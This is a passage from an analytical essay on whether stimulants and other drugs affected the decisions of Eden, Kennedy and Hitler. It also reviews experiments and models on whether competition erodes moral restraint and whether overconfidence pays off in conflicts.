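In April 1953 a surgeon damaged Eden's bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, while removing his gall bladder. According to *Iatrogenic Biliary Injury during Cholecystectomy* (2021), a surgeon in Boston repaired the duct that June, but the repair gradually narrowed and Eden suffered repeated infections. He took pethidine (an opioid painkiller), a barbiturate (a sedative) and an amphetamine.

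In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Eden, by then prime minister, secretly agreed with France that Israel would invade Egypt, which would give British and French troops an excuse to seize the canal. The troops landed in November, but American pressure on the pound soon forced Eden to accept a ceasefire. He resigned in January 1957.

People had long suspected that drugs clouded Eden's judgement. Morris (2006) reported in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* that David Owen, a former foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, had obtained a document by Eden's physician confirming a prescription for Drinamyl, which combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. Malcolm Lader, a pharmacologist, told Morris that people on Drinamyl lose their inhibitions and act out of character, and that larger doses can make them paranoid.

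Owen said that Eden would never have considered the invasion if he had been well. That could be true even if Drinamyl had no effect on him, because fever and poor sleep may impair judgment on their own. During the crisis Eden went into hospital with a temperature of 106°F (41°C). According to Stone-Lee's *Eden* (2006), his diaries suggest that he consulted doctors at least ten times between the nationalisation and the end of October. The prescription doesn't show how many tablets he took on any given day. Owen pointed out that patients often raise the dose without telling their doctor, but this doesn't establish that Eden did.

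People who knew Eden disagreed about his condition during the Suez crisis. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over Suez, said Eden had shouted down the telephone that he wanted Nasser destroyed. Robert Carr, a former private secretary, found it hard to believe that Eden's health had not decisively affected at least the conduct of his policy. But Peter Tapsell, a former assistant who watched the crisis from the Conservative Research Department, remembered him looking calm during appalling scenes in the Commons. *In defence of Anthony Eden* (Lexden, 2022) cites D. R. Thorpe's biography for the view that Eden was under great strain but directed the policy firmly.

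There are also good explanations for the invasion that have nothing to do with Eden's health. Tapsell told Stone-Lee that all of Britain's oil came through the canal. Eden compared Nasser to the fascist dictators of the 1930s, but so did Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition. The London Review of Books' *Anthony Eden* describes the traditional view that Eden wanted to look tough because his own backbenchers had taunted him for being weak. One backbencher said Eden invaded Egypt to prove he had "a real moustache".

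Eden also did not act alone. The thesis *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* concludes that many senior ministers joined in the secret agreement and that Conservative MPs would have supported the policy however the cabinet had reached it. When several ministers wavered on 4 November, Eden told three of the most senior that he would have to resign without their support, and the cabinet then backed him overwhelmingly. The Spectator (1958) called it "unfair and ridiculous" to put all the blame on Eden's illness when the whole cabinet was responsible. The French and Israeli governments chose the same war, and nobody attributes their decisions to Eden's drug use.

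Drinamyl might still have made Eden more reckless about the details, for example in assuming that the United States would tolerate an invasion just before a presidential election. But Prospect's *The shadows of Suez* notes that he had some of his greatest successes as foreign secretary in 1954, the year after the botched operation. So his illness did not always ruin his judgement, though it later got worse and he took more drugs for it.

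### Kennedy in Vienna

Kennedy had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol and other hormones, as well as bowel trouble and fractured vertebrae. His family's representatives kept his medical files closed for decades, until they let the historian Robert Dallek examine them for two days in 2002. *The Medical Ordeals of JFK* (Dallek, 2002) places Kennedy in a long tradition of presidents who hid their illnesses. *In J.F.K. File, Hidden Illness, Pain and Pills* (Altman and Purdum, 2002) reports that the files list steroids, painkillers, sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and Ritalin, and that he at times took as many as eight medicines a day.

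Those files contain nothing about Max Jacobson, a New York doctor who gave famous patients injections of amphetamine mixed with vitamins, hormones and animal cells. Evidence about him comes from other sources, including papers that Kennedy's secretary took when she left the White House. A biographer who used them describes two in HNN's *A Kennedy Biographer Assesses the Dallek Disclosures*. One is a bill showing that Jacobson saw the president about once a week. The other is a November 1961 letter in which Eugene Cohen, one of Kennedy's regular doctors, warned the president that such injections were not for people who "at any split second may have to decide the fate of the universe".

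In May 1961 Kennedy asked Jacobson to come to Vienna and inject him before his first summit with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to HistoryNet. Kennedy had just hurt his back planting a tree in Ottawa and was using crutches in private. *Berlin 1961* (Kempe, 2011) adds that Kennedy's official doctor, Janet Travell, was also giving him two or three injections a day of procaine, a local anaesthetic. According to *A J.F.K. Footnote* (Owen, 2008), Kennedy received the amphetamine injection 45 minutes before the meeting.

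The summit went badly. Khrushchev talked of war over Berlin, and Kennedy told a reporter it was the worst thing in his life. The historian Michael Beschloss thought the meeting helped convince Khrushchev that he could get away with putting missiles in Cuba (*Summit Meetings, Past and Present, Are Grist to an American Historian*). So the drug is supposed to have changed the impression Kennedy made, rather than any particular decision.

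IrishCentral's *For President Kennedy, Dr. Max Jacobson became Dr. Feelgood* quotes a passage in which Dallek suggests that Kennedy may have lost his edge as the injection wore off during the afternoon. Kempe lists overconfidence among the possible side effects, with bouts of depression between doses. Dallek's theory is possible but hard to test, because people can attribute Kennedy's seeming weakness to the amphetamine wearing off, but could also have blamed the drug if he had blustered. Kempe concludes that nobody will know how the injections affected the talks.

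The journalism professor Richard Reeves gave Little (2018) a simpler explanation: Kennedy's main problem was poor preparation for a more experienced opponent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also thought him unprepared for Khrushchev's brutality, according to the Atlantic Council. Kennedy arrived only weeks after the Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles, which had already made him look weak.

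### The missile crisis

Sixteen months later, when American spy planes found the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy resisted advice to bomb them and negotiated their removal. During the crisis he was taking antibiotics, medicine for his bowels, and increased doses of hydrocortisone and testosterone, but Dallek told Altman and Purdum that tape recordings from the time show him lucid and in firm command. According to ABC News' *JFK Took Many Drugs for Secret Health Problems*, Kennedy had also taken steroids and painkillers during the Bay of Pigs, so he was on similar medicines for one of his worst decisions and his most admired one.

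Owen credits part of the improvement to better care. From October 1961 Hans Kraus, another doctor, did much to improve Kennedy's health, and he was appalled to learn that Kennedy was still having a few amphetamine injections. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, was worried enough to have the FBI examine Jacobson's vials in June 1962. But no published record shows whether the president had an injection during the crisis, so comparing Vienna with October 1962 may not show the difference between Kennedy on amphetamine and off it.

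In *Mental states and political decisions*, the war historian Lawrence Freedman (2011) sees no need for a medical explanation of Kennedy's decisions. He argues that in both 1961 and 1962 Kennedy wanted to avoid looking weak and to avoid escalation. In 1961 Kennedy inherited a plan that was well advanced and didn't question the CIA and the military closely enough. After it failed, he was far more careful with their advice the next year. Freedman accepts that Kennedy was in pain and on poor form in Vienna, but finds no evidence that illness led him to any wild decision.

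The argument for crediting drugs with Kennedy's handling of the October 1962 crisis is about as weak as the one about Vienna. In a laboratory study, eight days of extra hydrocortisone made volunteers more cautious about money, and Kennedy took extra hydrocortisone during the crisis. But he was replacing a hormone that his body lacked, and he was also taking extra testosterone, which supposedly makes men bolder.

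### Hitler and Morell's notebooks

Theodor Morell, a fashionable Berlin doctor, began treating Hitler for intestinal pains in 1936. He kept detailed but chaotic notes because he feared that the Gestapo would punish him if Hitler died. The journalist and novelist Norman Ohler used these notes for *Blitzed*, a bestseller that portrays Hitler as an addict whose judgement was clouded by the drugs Morell gave him.

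In *Blitzed*, Norman Ohler counted 89 remedies in the notes of Hitler's doctor, Theodor Morell, including 17 that acted on the mind. Morell began giving Hitler Eukodal, a strong opioid, in mid-1943. After a bomb perforated Hitler's eardrums in July 1944, another doctor treated him with cocaine 50 times in 75 days. The military historian Antony Beevor, who reviewed the book favourably in *The New York Review of Books*, thought the drugs had certainly contributed to Hitler's fantasies about the progress of the war.

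Richard Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, rejected the central claim in *Hitler and the Nazis were high on drugs*, published by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. Evans wrote that medically qualified authors had already examined Morell's casebooks and concluded that Hitler was not an addict, and that Ohler had ignored them. He recommended *Was Hitler Ill?* by Henrik Eberle and Hans-Joachim Neumann instead. He also feared that readers would see drug use as an excuse for Hitler's crimes.

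Morell's notes are too vague to settle the dispute. Day after day he wrote only "injection as always", which could mean glucose or morphine, so nobody can add up the doses. Even a firm diagnosis of addiction would explain little about the war, because Hitler had invaded Poland, France and the Soviet Union before Morell gave him Eukodal. Beevor also reports that setbacks on the eastern front made Hitler demand more drugs. If so, heavy drug use and disastrous leadership are linked partly because the disasters led to more drug use.

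Ohler makes a similar claim about Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. In May 1940 Hitler halted his tanks before they reached Dunkirk, which helped the British army escape. Overy's *High Hitler* summarises Ohler's explanation that Göring was high on morphine when he assured Hitler that aircraft could defeat the British without the tanks. Beevor, who otherwise admires Ohler's book, doubts this explanation because the ground was too soft for tanks, the crews were exhausted, and the vehicles badly needed repair before the next battle. Göring may well have been on morphine, but a sober commander could have given the same advice.

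### The White House medical unit

The most recent evidence concerns staff rather than a leader. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Department of Defense (DoD) received complaints about the military doctors who work in the White House. The inspector general published the results in *Evaluation of the DoD Internal Controls Related to Patient Eligibility* (2024), after the White House Military Office spent three years reviewing a draft.

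Former staff said that before a big overseas trip they made up packets of Ambien, a sleeping pill, and Provigil, a brand of modafinil, often with five tablets to a bag. Senior officials or their assistants collected the packets, and nobody checked who would take the pills. One witness recalled a doctor asking for some Provigil as a leaving present for a colleague.

From 2017 to 2019 the unit ordered 4,180 tablets of Provigil and 8,900 of Ambien. That is about four Provigil tablets a day, each 100 mg, or half the dose that many of the laboratory studies used. But officials said that most of the medicines they stocked expired unused, so the orders are a poor guide to how many tablets people took. The unit kept its records for only two years, and it gave the inspectors 11 sample prescriptions for controlled drugs with all patient details blacked out.

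The evaluation shows that people close to the president could easily get a stimulant without a proper prescription. It doesn't identify any president who took one or any decision that a pill affected. The purpose seems to have been to help travelers sleep on flights across several time zones and stay awake in meetings. Someone who wanted an edge over a foreign delegation could have exploited the same loose controls, but none of the published testimony mentions that motive.

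### Separating the drug from the illness

It is hard to isolate a drug's effect on a leader's decisions because leaders aren't given drugs at random, as patients in a trial are. They take them when they are already sick, sleepless or frightened, and any of these can change a decision. Freedman gives the example of the Shah of Iran, who was dying of cancer in 1978 while protests spread. He didn't want his legacy to be a civil war, and he wavered between reform and a crackdown without carrying out either. If his doctors had also been giving him amphetamine, someone would surely have blamed the drug for his indecision. Withholding Drinamyl from Eden might not have helped, because he would still have had an infected bile duct and perhaps less energy to deal with Nasser.

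The choice of cases adds to the problem, because studying only failures can make a drug look harmful when it had no effect. Suppose that 40 leaders face a crisis, 20 of them take stimulants, and half of each group fail, so the drug makes no difference. If historians search the medical files only of leaders who failed, they will find ten who failed on stimulants and none who succeeded on them. Historians are drawn to this kind of search for Suez because it ended in humiliation. Kennedy's files are more useful than most because they cover a triumph as well as failures.

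People also judge a decision by how it turned out. Freedman points out that Margaret Thatcher took an enormous gamble when she sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982. People remember her resolve because she won, but if she had lost, they would still be arguing about her recklessness and probably her health.

A better test would compare the same leader on days with and without the drug, using dated records of each dose and full minutes of what was said. Eden's prescription survives without a record of doses, and the notes on Hitler's injections often omit what was in them. Kennedy's White House tapes come closest to full minutes, but the medical files historians would compare with them omit Jacobson.

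### Did anyone do it because of a rival?

Of these leaders, Kennedy at Vienna came closest to using drugs to compete with a rival. He arranged the injection specifically for his meeting with Khrushchev, his main opponent, and wanted Khrushchev to take him seriously. He had also liked Jacobson's treatments during the 1960 election campaign against Richard Nixon. But there is no sign that he thought either man was taking anything. In November 1961 he asked for a repeat of the Vienna treatment before a cello recital at the White House, where he had no rival. He seems to have used the injections to get through demanding occasions while hiding how ill he was.

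Eden took his drugs for pain and for the side effects of other drugs, and Hitler first went to Morell about his stomach. Eden and Kennedy wanted to look strong, partly because of their rivals, but neither was copying a rival's drug use, so this was not an enhancement race. Secrecy also made copying unlikely. Kennedy denied in 1960 that he had Addison's disease, and his opponents did not know about his injections.

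Concern about an enemy's stamina is easier to find lower down the chain of command. According to Beevor, American athletes' use of the amphetamine Benzedrine at the 1936 Olympics prompted a Berlin company to develop a stronger drug, the methamphetamine tablet Pervitin. Otto Ranke, who directed the German army's research on the physiology of soldiers, tested it and found that men on Pervitin kept going longer but made far more mistakes in calculations. He favoured it anyway because he wanted German troops to be still moving when the enemy had collapsed from exhaustion, not because he believed the enemy was already drugged. He was also choosing for other people. The army ordered 35 million tablets for the invasion of France, and Evans says that most went to tank crews.

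## Whether competition weakens moral restraint without any drug

Eden and Kennedy would have wanted to look strong in front of their rivals even without drugs. If competition alone makes people less scrupulous, testing leaders for drugs would do little to preserve their moral restraint. Economists have studied the effect of competition by putting people in contests and markets and recording how often they cheat or let others come to harm. On average, competition seems to make people behave slightly worse, but the effect varies a great deal with the situation.

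### The price of a mouse

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment in 2013. They showed people in Bonn a video of mice dying in gas, then gave them a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them.

When people decided alone, 45.9% took €10 and let the mouse die. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died only if they agreed. 72.2% of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The figure was 76% in a larger market, which had nine sellers and seven buyers according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt and can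 tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they didn't.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, rejected this interpretation. They pointed out that most shoppers take or leave a fixed price, so the people who decided alone were more like ordinary customers than those who bargained. The share of mice that died was also almost the same when people decided alone (45.9%) as when two people bargained (47.7%), because a willing seller still needed a willing buyer.

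If traders had kept the scruples of people who decided alone, the expected share of mice killed would have been higher than the roughly 21% that Falk and Szech estimated. They reached that figure by requiring both traders to be willing (0.459 × 0.459), but someone who would settle for €5 could leave €15 for a more reluctant partner.

Breyer and Weimann also objected that the experiment changed several things at once. People who decided alone made one decision, whereas the traders bargained over ten rounds, only one of which, chosen at random, counted.

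### Repetition or rivalry?

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. Students in Zurich chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs, either once or ten times. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

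| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces the result of the mouse experiment, but the market made no detectable difference when the number of decisions was the same.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the studies counted willing people. Both classed people as willing if they accepted 10 or less in any of the ten rounds, so someone with a one in ten chance of giving in each round would be classed as willing 65% of the time. But counting doesn't explain the whole effect, because about 57% were still willing, both alone and in the market, when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have made one generous choice may feel entitled to a selfish one. If so, an official who faces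 the same temptation every week may eventually give in even without a rival.

Bartling and colleagues stress that their results do not rule out markets eroding morals in some cases. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) also had people decide alone repeatedly, and still found that people behaved somewhat worse in a small market.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

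These studies used different versions of a market and different measures of morality, which may partly explain why their results disagree. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, randomly selected 50 and were able to run 45. In January 2022, 18,123 people recruited online took part, about 400 per design. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an experiment and to either compete or not.

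About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity. In one design, people earned 10p for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could gain by lying. Those in the competition group also got a 70p bonus if they reported more than another participant. In another design, the person who completed the most tasks in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity.

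On average, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations. If each person who competed were paired with one who did not, the competitor would behave worse in about 52 pairs out of 100 and better in about 48. Such a small shift can still matter at the extremes, because if competition shifted everyone equally, the number of people per thousand who behaved very badly might rise from 23 to 28.

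The effect also differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition made people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten. A team that ran one randomly chosen design could easily get any result from −0.48, a substantial worsening, to +0.31, a clear improvement. So even a flawless mouse experiment could not have settled whether competition generally weakens moral restraint.

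Two findings also cast doubt on the small average effect. The teams rated one another's designs, and the higher-rated half showed no clear effect, although ratings did not predict the size of the effect across all 45 designs. In four designs, dropout rates seemed to differ between the competition and control groups. Without those four, the average effect shrinks to about 0.07 standard deviations.

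Huber and colleagues note that participants competed online against strangers, which may have made them care less about winning. The average bonus could not exceed £1.70. People competing with a hated rival for control of a company might behave much worse, or they might take more care because the harm would be real and others would find out.

Some of the designs also can't distinguish the effect of competing from the effect of losing. In one, participants received symbolic medals according to their rank and could then pay a little to raise or lower other people's earnings, while the control group didn't learn their ranks. If the competitors were meaner, it might be because those who came last were resentful. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to assign wins and losses at random and compare both groups with people who had not competed. The difference matters for an enhancement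 race because, if losing weakens moral restraint, the main concern would be rivals who are falling behind.

### "Someone else would do it"

Competition can also give people an excuse to make a harmful deal, because a rival may make it if they refuse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told MPs that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would quickly take its place. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, cite his argument as an example of this excuse, which economists call the replacement logic.

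In another experiment with mice, 46.0% of the people who decided alone about one mouse took €10 and let it die. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group had chosen. Each person who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did so, eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% took the money, and all the groups' mice died. People were more likely to take the money if they thought that someone else in their group would.

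Most of those deaths would have happened without any decline in scruples. If each member of a group of eight has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. The moral change is the rise in the share of people taking the money, from 46.0% to 58.6%. The people in these groups were not competing, since one person's €10 did not reduce anyone else's, but rivals can use the same excuse.

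Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse that someone else would make the deal anyway, using a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each deal earned the traders money but cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The first deals were lucrative, but in the last ones the buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. When each trader could make only one deal, refusing reduced the total number of deals, and 16% of traders tried to make the least profitable ones. When each could make three, 32% did. When any trader could make all 15, refusing had almost no effect on the total because others could step in, and 83% tried.

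The traders rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but many traded anyway. In a further test, Ziegler and colleagues showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others figures from a session in which few had. Those who expected more trading by others traded more themselves, which is good evidence that beliefs about what others will do affect behaviour. A company that thinks its rivals will build a dangerous system anyway is in a similar position.

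It is less clear whether social disapproval can stop people from using the excuse. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Bartling and Özdemir reported that people used it only when no social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. In the published version (2023), they concluded only that their data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect. However, the traders who cancelled vaccine donations broke such a norm even though they recognised it.

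### Cheaper harm and costlier scruples

Rivals may also undercut one another until they do harm for very little money. Prices fell in the larger mouse market, which Falk and Szech took as further evidence that morals were eroding. But prices can fall without anyone becoming less scrupulous. A seller who would always have accepted €4 might get €12 when buyers are plentiful and only €5 when other sellers offer the same thing.

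*Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016) compared markets in which a trade cancelled a donation for a measles vaccine with markets in which it harmed nobody. Prices were almost the same and depended mainly on the number of buyers relative to sellers. People showed their scruples by trading less often when a trade cancelled a donation. A low price for doing harm is therefore poor evidence that competition has weakened the moral restraint of the people who accept it.

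Competition can also change what it costs to behave well. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that its effects on this cost often cancel out. In a fiercer market, a firm that raises its prices to pay for better conduct loses more customers, but it loses less money on each one because profit margins are thinner.

Suppose a farmer can treat hens better for an extra £1 per box of eggs and considers the improvement worth £1.20 per box. The improvement is worth making whether the farmer sells 100 boxes or 1,000, so competition that changes the number sold does not change the decision.

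This result holds only if prices can move freely. A doctor whose fees are fixed by the state can't attract patients by charging less, but can attract them by signing unwarranted sick notes. More competition makes this more tempting. A race for one large prize is similar if the prize stays the same size however many rivals enter.

Customers must also be able to see how each firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, showed that competition can lower standards when customers know only the reputation of the whole industry. If customers would pay 60p more per box for humane eggs, a farmer who improves conditions gets back 30p per box in an industry of two equal farms but only 6p in an industry of ten. If customers prefer unethical conduct, competition can raise standards instead, because each firm gains less by behaving badly.

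### Whether the unscrupulous take over

Competition could make an industry less scrupulous by driving out the most scrupulous people, even if no one's character changes. Ponthiere and Stevens (2025) argue in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* that competitive pressure causes less ethical suppliers to replace highly ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole accept part of this argument. In the egg example, if competition cuts the profit on each box to 80p, a farmer who spends £1 per box on the hens loses 20p per box and must lower standards or close.

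Selection did not explain the results of the vaccine experiment. When any trader could make every deal, a few unscrupulous people could have done all the trading. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups only of people whose scruples, measured beforehand, were close to average. These groups traded just as heavily, which suggests that ordinary people were using the replacement excuse. But the market lasted only four rounds, and nobody could go bankrupt, lose a job or win promotion. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about companies that spend years promoting their most ruthless managers.

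### The case that markets make people better

Many eighteenth-century thinkers expected commerce to improve people. Montesquieu wrote of *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, and Adam Smith thought markets had a civilising effect. The argument is that people who want to trade again have a reason to keep their promises, and that dealing with strangers teaches them to trust people outside their family or village. Karl Marx, however, expected markets to encourage dishonesty.

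Some evidence links markets to greater fairness and generosity. Bartling and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Joseph Henrich and others, which found that people in societies more involved in markets cared more about fairness. This is a correlation, and fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2022 experiment in which people who had done well together in a game representing a market became more generous when they later divided money.

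Moral restraint can also survive direct competition. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013) found in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* that responsible behaviour in a laboratory market largely persisted when more sellers competed and when consumers had less information. Fair products continued to sell alongside unfair ones. People behaved slightly worse in the market than when they decided alone. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Swiss consumers made the fair choice about 14 percentage points less often in the market, though the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis.

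Both sides may be right, but about the treatment of different people. A trader has good reason to be fair to a customer who might return, but the mouse and the children waiting for vaccines had nothing to trade. A company head who needs loyal suppliers may learn to treat them well while caring less about outsiders. A commander doesn't rely on future dealings with civilians on the other side, so he lacks that reason to spare them.

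## Whether the overconfident and the risk-tolerant win conflicts

Rivals have reason to copy a leader who has shed doubt or pity only if he wins, or seems to. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009, published in *Nature* in 2011) describes a model in which overconfidence is often an advantage, even though it leads people into fights they will lose. In the model, whether it is an advantage depends mainly on r/c, the value of the prize divided by the cost of fighting for it.

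### Two rivals and one prize

Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each pays c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither does, nobody gets it. A rival's average payoff is

E(f) = pW(r − c) + pL(−c) + pO·r

Here pW is the chance of fighting and winning, pL the chance of fighting and losing, and pO the chance of taking the prize unopposed. E(f) is expected fitness, because the model comes from evolutionary biology. Staying out has no effect on fitness, so it adds no term.

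Each rival makes a claim if he thinks he is stronger. If both could judge this perfectly, they would never fight, because the weaker would always stand aside. But each misjudges the other's strength, and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it by the same amount. Each may also be biased about his own strength, and the bias that brings the most gain spreads because successful rivals survive or others imitate them.

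| Prize-to-cost ratio | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident rivals or, if misjudgements are small, everyone accurate |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident or, if misjudgements are moderate, a mix of accurate and very underconfident rivals |

These thresholds apply when a misjudgement can take only two values, one too high and one too low. If misjudgements instead follow a bell curve, underconfidence switches to overconfidence at a single ratio of about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only at exactly that ratio.

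The best amount of overconfidence also grows with uncertainty about the opponent. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most extreme overconfidence where the prize is large and people know least, as with new technologies and untested leaders or enemies.

### A prize worth twice the fight

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a fight costs each side 50, so r/c is 2. Let differences in strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, let each rival misjudge the other by 1, and let an overconfident rival overrate himself by 1. The table shows the first rival's average payoff.

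| | Second rival accurate | Second rival overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| First rival accurate | 33 | 17 |
| First rival overconfident | 42 | 26 |

A rival gains about 9 by being overconfident, whether or not the other rival is, but when both are overconfident each gets 26 instead of the 33 they would get if neither were. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the doping example, with a false belief in place of the drug.

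An overconfident rival's advantage comes from claiming the prize more often. Against an accurate opponent, it fights and wins 17% of the time, fights and loses 15% of the time, and takes the prize unopposed 41% of the time. For an accurate rival, the figures are 9%, 9% and 33%. The gains from the extra prizes outweigh the losses from the extra defeats.

Companies in a winner-takes-all technology race may believe that they would get nothing by staying out, and that trying and failing would lose them much less than the market is worth. This comparison includes only the losses a company itself counts, which may not include an accident that harms other people.

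When the prize is neither very large nor very small relative to the harm from fighting, overconfidence is an advantage only while not too many rivals share it. If the prize is worth 100 and the harm from fighting is also 100, an overconfident rival averages 50 against an underconfident one but 2 against another overconfident one. An underconfident rival averages 26 against another underconfident one and 14 against an overconfident one. The population settles at about two-thirds overconfident, so anyone deciding whether to become bolder would need to know how bold the others are.

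### A fight that costs five times the prize

Now suppose a fight costs 500 and the prize stays at 100, so r/c is 0.2. Two rivals who both underrate themselves by 1 never fight. They average 26 each, although almost half the time neither claims the prize. An overconfident newcomer among such rivals takes the prize unopposed 62% of the time, but 12% of the time he fights a stronger opponent and loses 500, so he averages only 2. Two overconfident rivals lose an average of 189 each.

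Nuclear war is a more extreme case, since hardly any prize is worth the destruction of one's own cities, and the winner might not be able to collect it. Under the model, leaders who underrate their chances therefore do better.

But the model leaves out bluffing and assumes that nobody can see how confident a rival is. In a real crisis, a cautious government may back down because its opponent looks reckless. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models the two traits together, with penalties for exposed bluffs, and finds conditions in which both spread.

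A sincere belief may also be more convincing than a pretence, as the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has argued. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) quote President George W. Bush on confidence in success: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." This is probably the best argument for a drug that removes doubt instead of hiding it. The argument fails if both sides take the drug, because then neither backs down.

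### Boldness without the false belief

van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, pointed out that a perfectly rational rival could do just as well with accurate beliefs. He would simply make a claim even when the opponent seemed slightly stronger.

In the example where r/c is 2, suppose the opponent looks stronger by half a unit. Each rival misjudges the other by one unit, so the opponent is really either one and a half units stronger or half a unit weaker. Small differences in strength are more common than large ones, so there is a 73% chance that the opponent is weaker, and a weaker opponent will stay out half the time. Claiming the prize is worth about 41 on average, compared with nothing for staying out. Someone who fights only when they look stronger would miss this gain unless overconfidence led them to claim the prize anyway.

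The bold policy wins in the model, and overconfidence is only one way to arrive at it. Johnson and Fowler accept that people with enough tolerance for risk could make the same choices, but argue that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it is a quicker and simpler route. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) were not satisfied with such explanations. They distinguished a bias in what people believe from a bias in the results they get, and argued that only the first can be part of an optimal strategy.

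The distinction matters for self-enhancement because an executive with analysts and a week to think can decide to contest close calls without believing anything false. A drug that distorted his judgement would add little, unless perhaps he knew a gamble was good but couldn't bring himself to take it.

### Imitation, bargaining and who pays

In the model, whatever earns the most on average is assumed to spread. But people tend to imitate conspicuous winners, who may have been lucky. Suppose 100 cautious founders each end up with £1 million, while 100 bold ones each take a 10% chance of £5 million and otherwise get nothing. The bold founders average only half as much, yet about ten of them will be richer than every cautious founder. Van Veelen and Nowak make the same point about roulette, where the biggest winners are people who played often, even though playing loses money on average. An enhancement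 that made founders bolder could therefore spread even if it made most of them poorer.

The rivals in the model also cannot negotiate. In the first example, they could split the prize and get 50 each, instead of the 26 each gets when both are overconfident. Overconfidence can also prevent such a deal. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20, whoever wins. If both correctly put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects 30 from fighting and would accept any split that gives it more. If both believe their chance is 75%, each expects 55, and no split of 100 can give both that much.

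When the rivals are heads of government, the most doubtful assumption is that fighters bear their own costs. Suppose a war costs each country 500 and the prize is worth 100, but each leader enjoys the whole prize and bears only a tenth of the cost. For the country r/c is 0.2, which favours caution, but for the leader it is 2, which favours overconfidence. By the figures above, two overconfident leaders would each gain 26 on average, while each country would lose 189.

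Nuclear war weakens this argument because it could easily kill a leader, though one with a deep bunker may expect to survive. Unequal harm matters even without such leaders. In simulations where fighting harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence takes over once r/c exceeds about 0.45, rather than 0.7.

### Overconfident states on a grid

In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman simulated wars among 50 states on a map of 900 provinces. Each state multiplied its own resources by a confidence factor when deciding whether to attack. A state with a factor of 2 estimated its own strength at twice the true value, but estimated its neighbours' strength correctly. In each round, each state attacked the neighbour it had the best chance of beating, if it estimated that chance at above 50%. Real strength determined the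 odds of winning, and the winner took a province.

The states started out unbiased on average. In 200 runs, overconfident states usually came to dominate, and they did so on maps of different sizes and with different numbers of states. Across these variations, the typical survivor overrated its strength by about 60%, but extremely overconfident states did badly.

Overconfident states fought more often. Many destroyed themselves, but a few won several wars in a row, and their new provinces gave them the resources to win more. Overconfident states also tended to attack weak neighbours at the same time as other aggressors, which forced the victim to divide its defences. Cautious states fought mostly when stronger neighbours attacked them, so they slowly lost territory.

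When Johnson and colleagues changed the simulation so that fighting damaged both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage grew. The simulated states could not form defensive alliances, which would have protected the weak. The researchers think overconfidence is no longer an advantage in war because of international intervention, determined insurgents and the public's low tolerance of casualties. The simulation is better evidence of how empires grew in the past than of what a president should do now.

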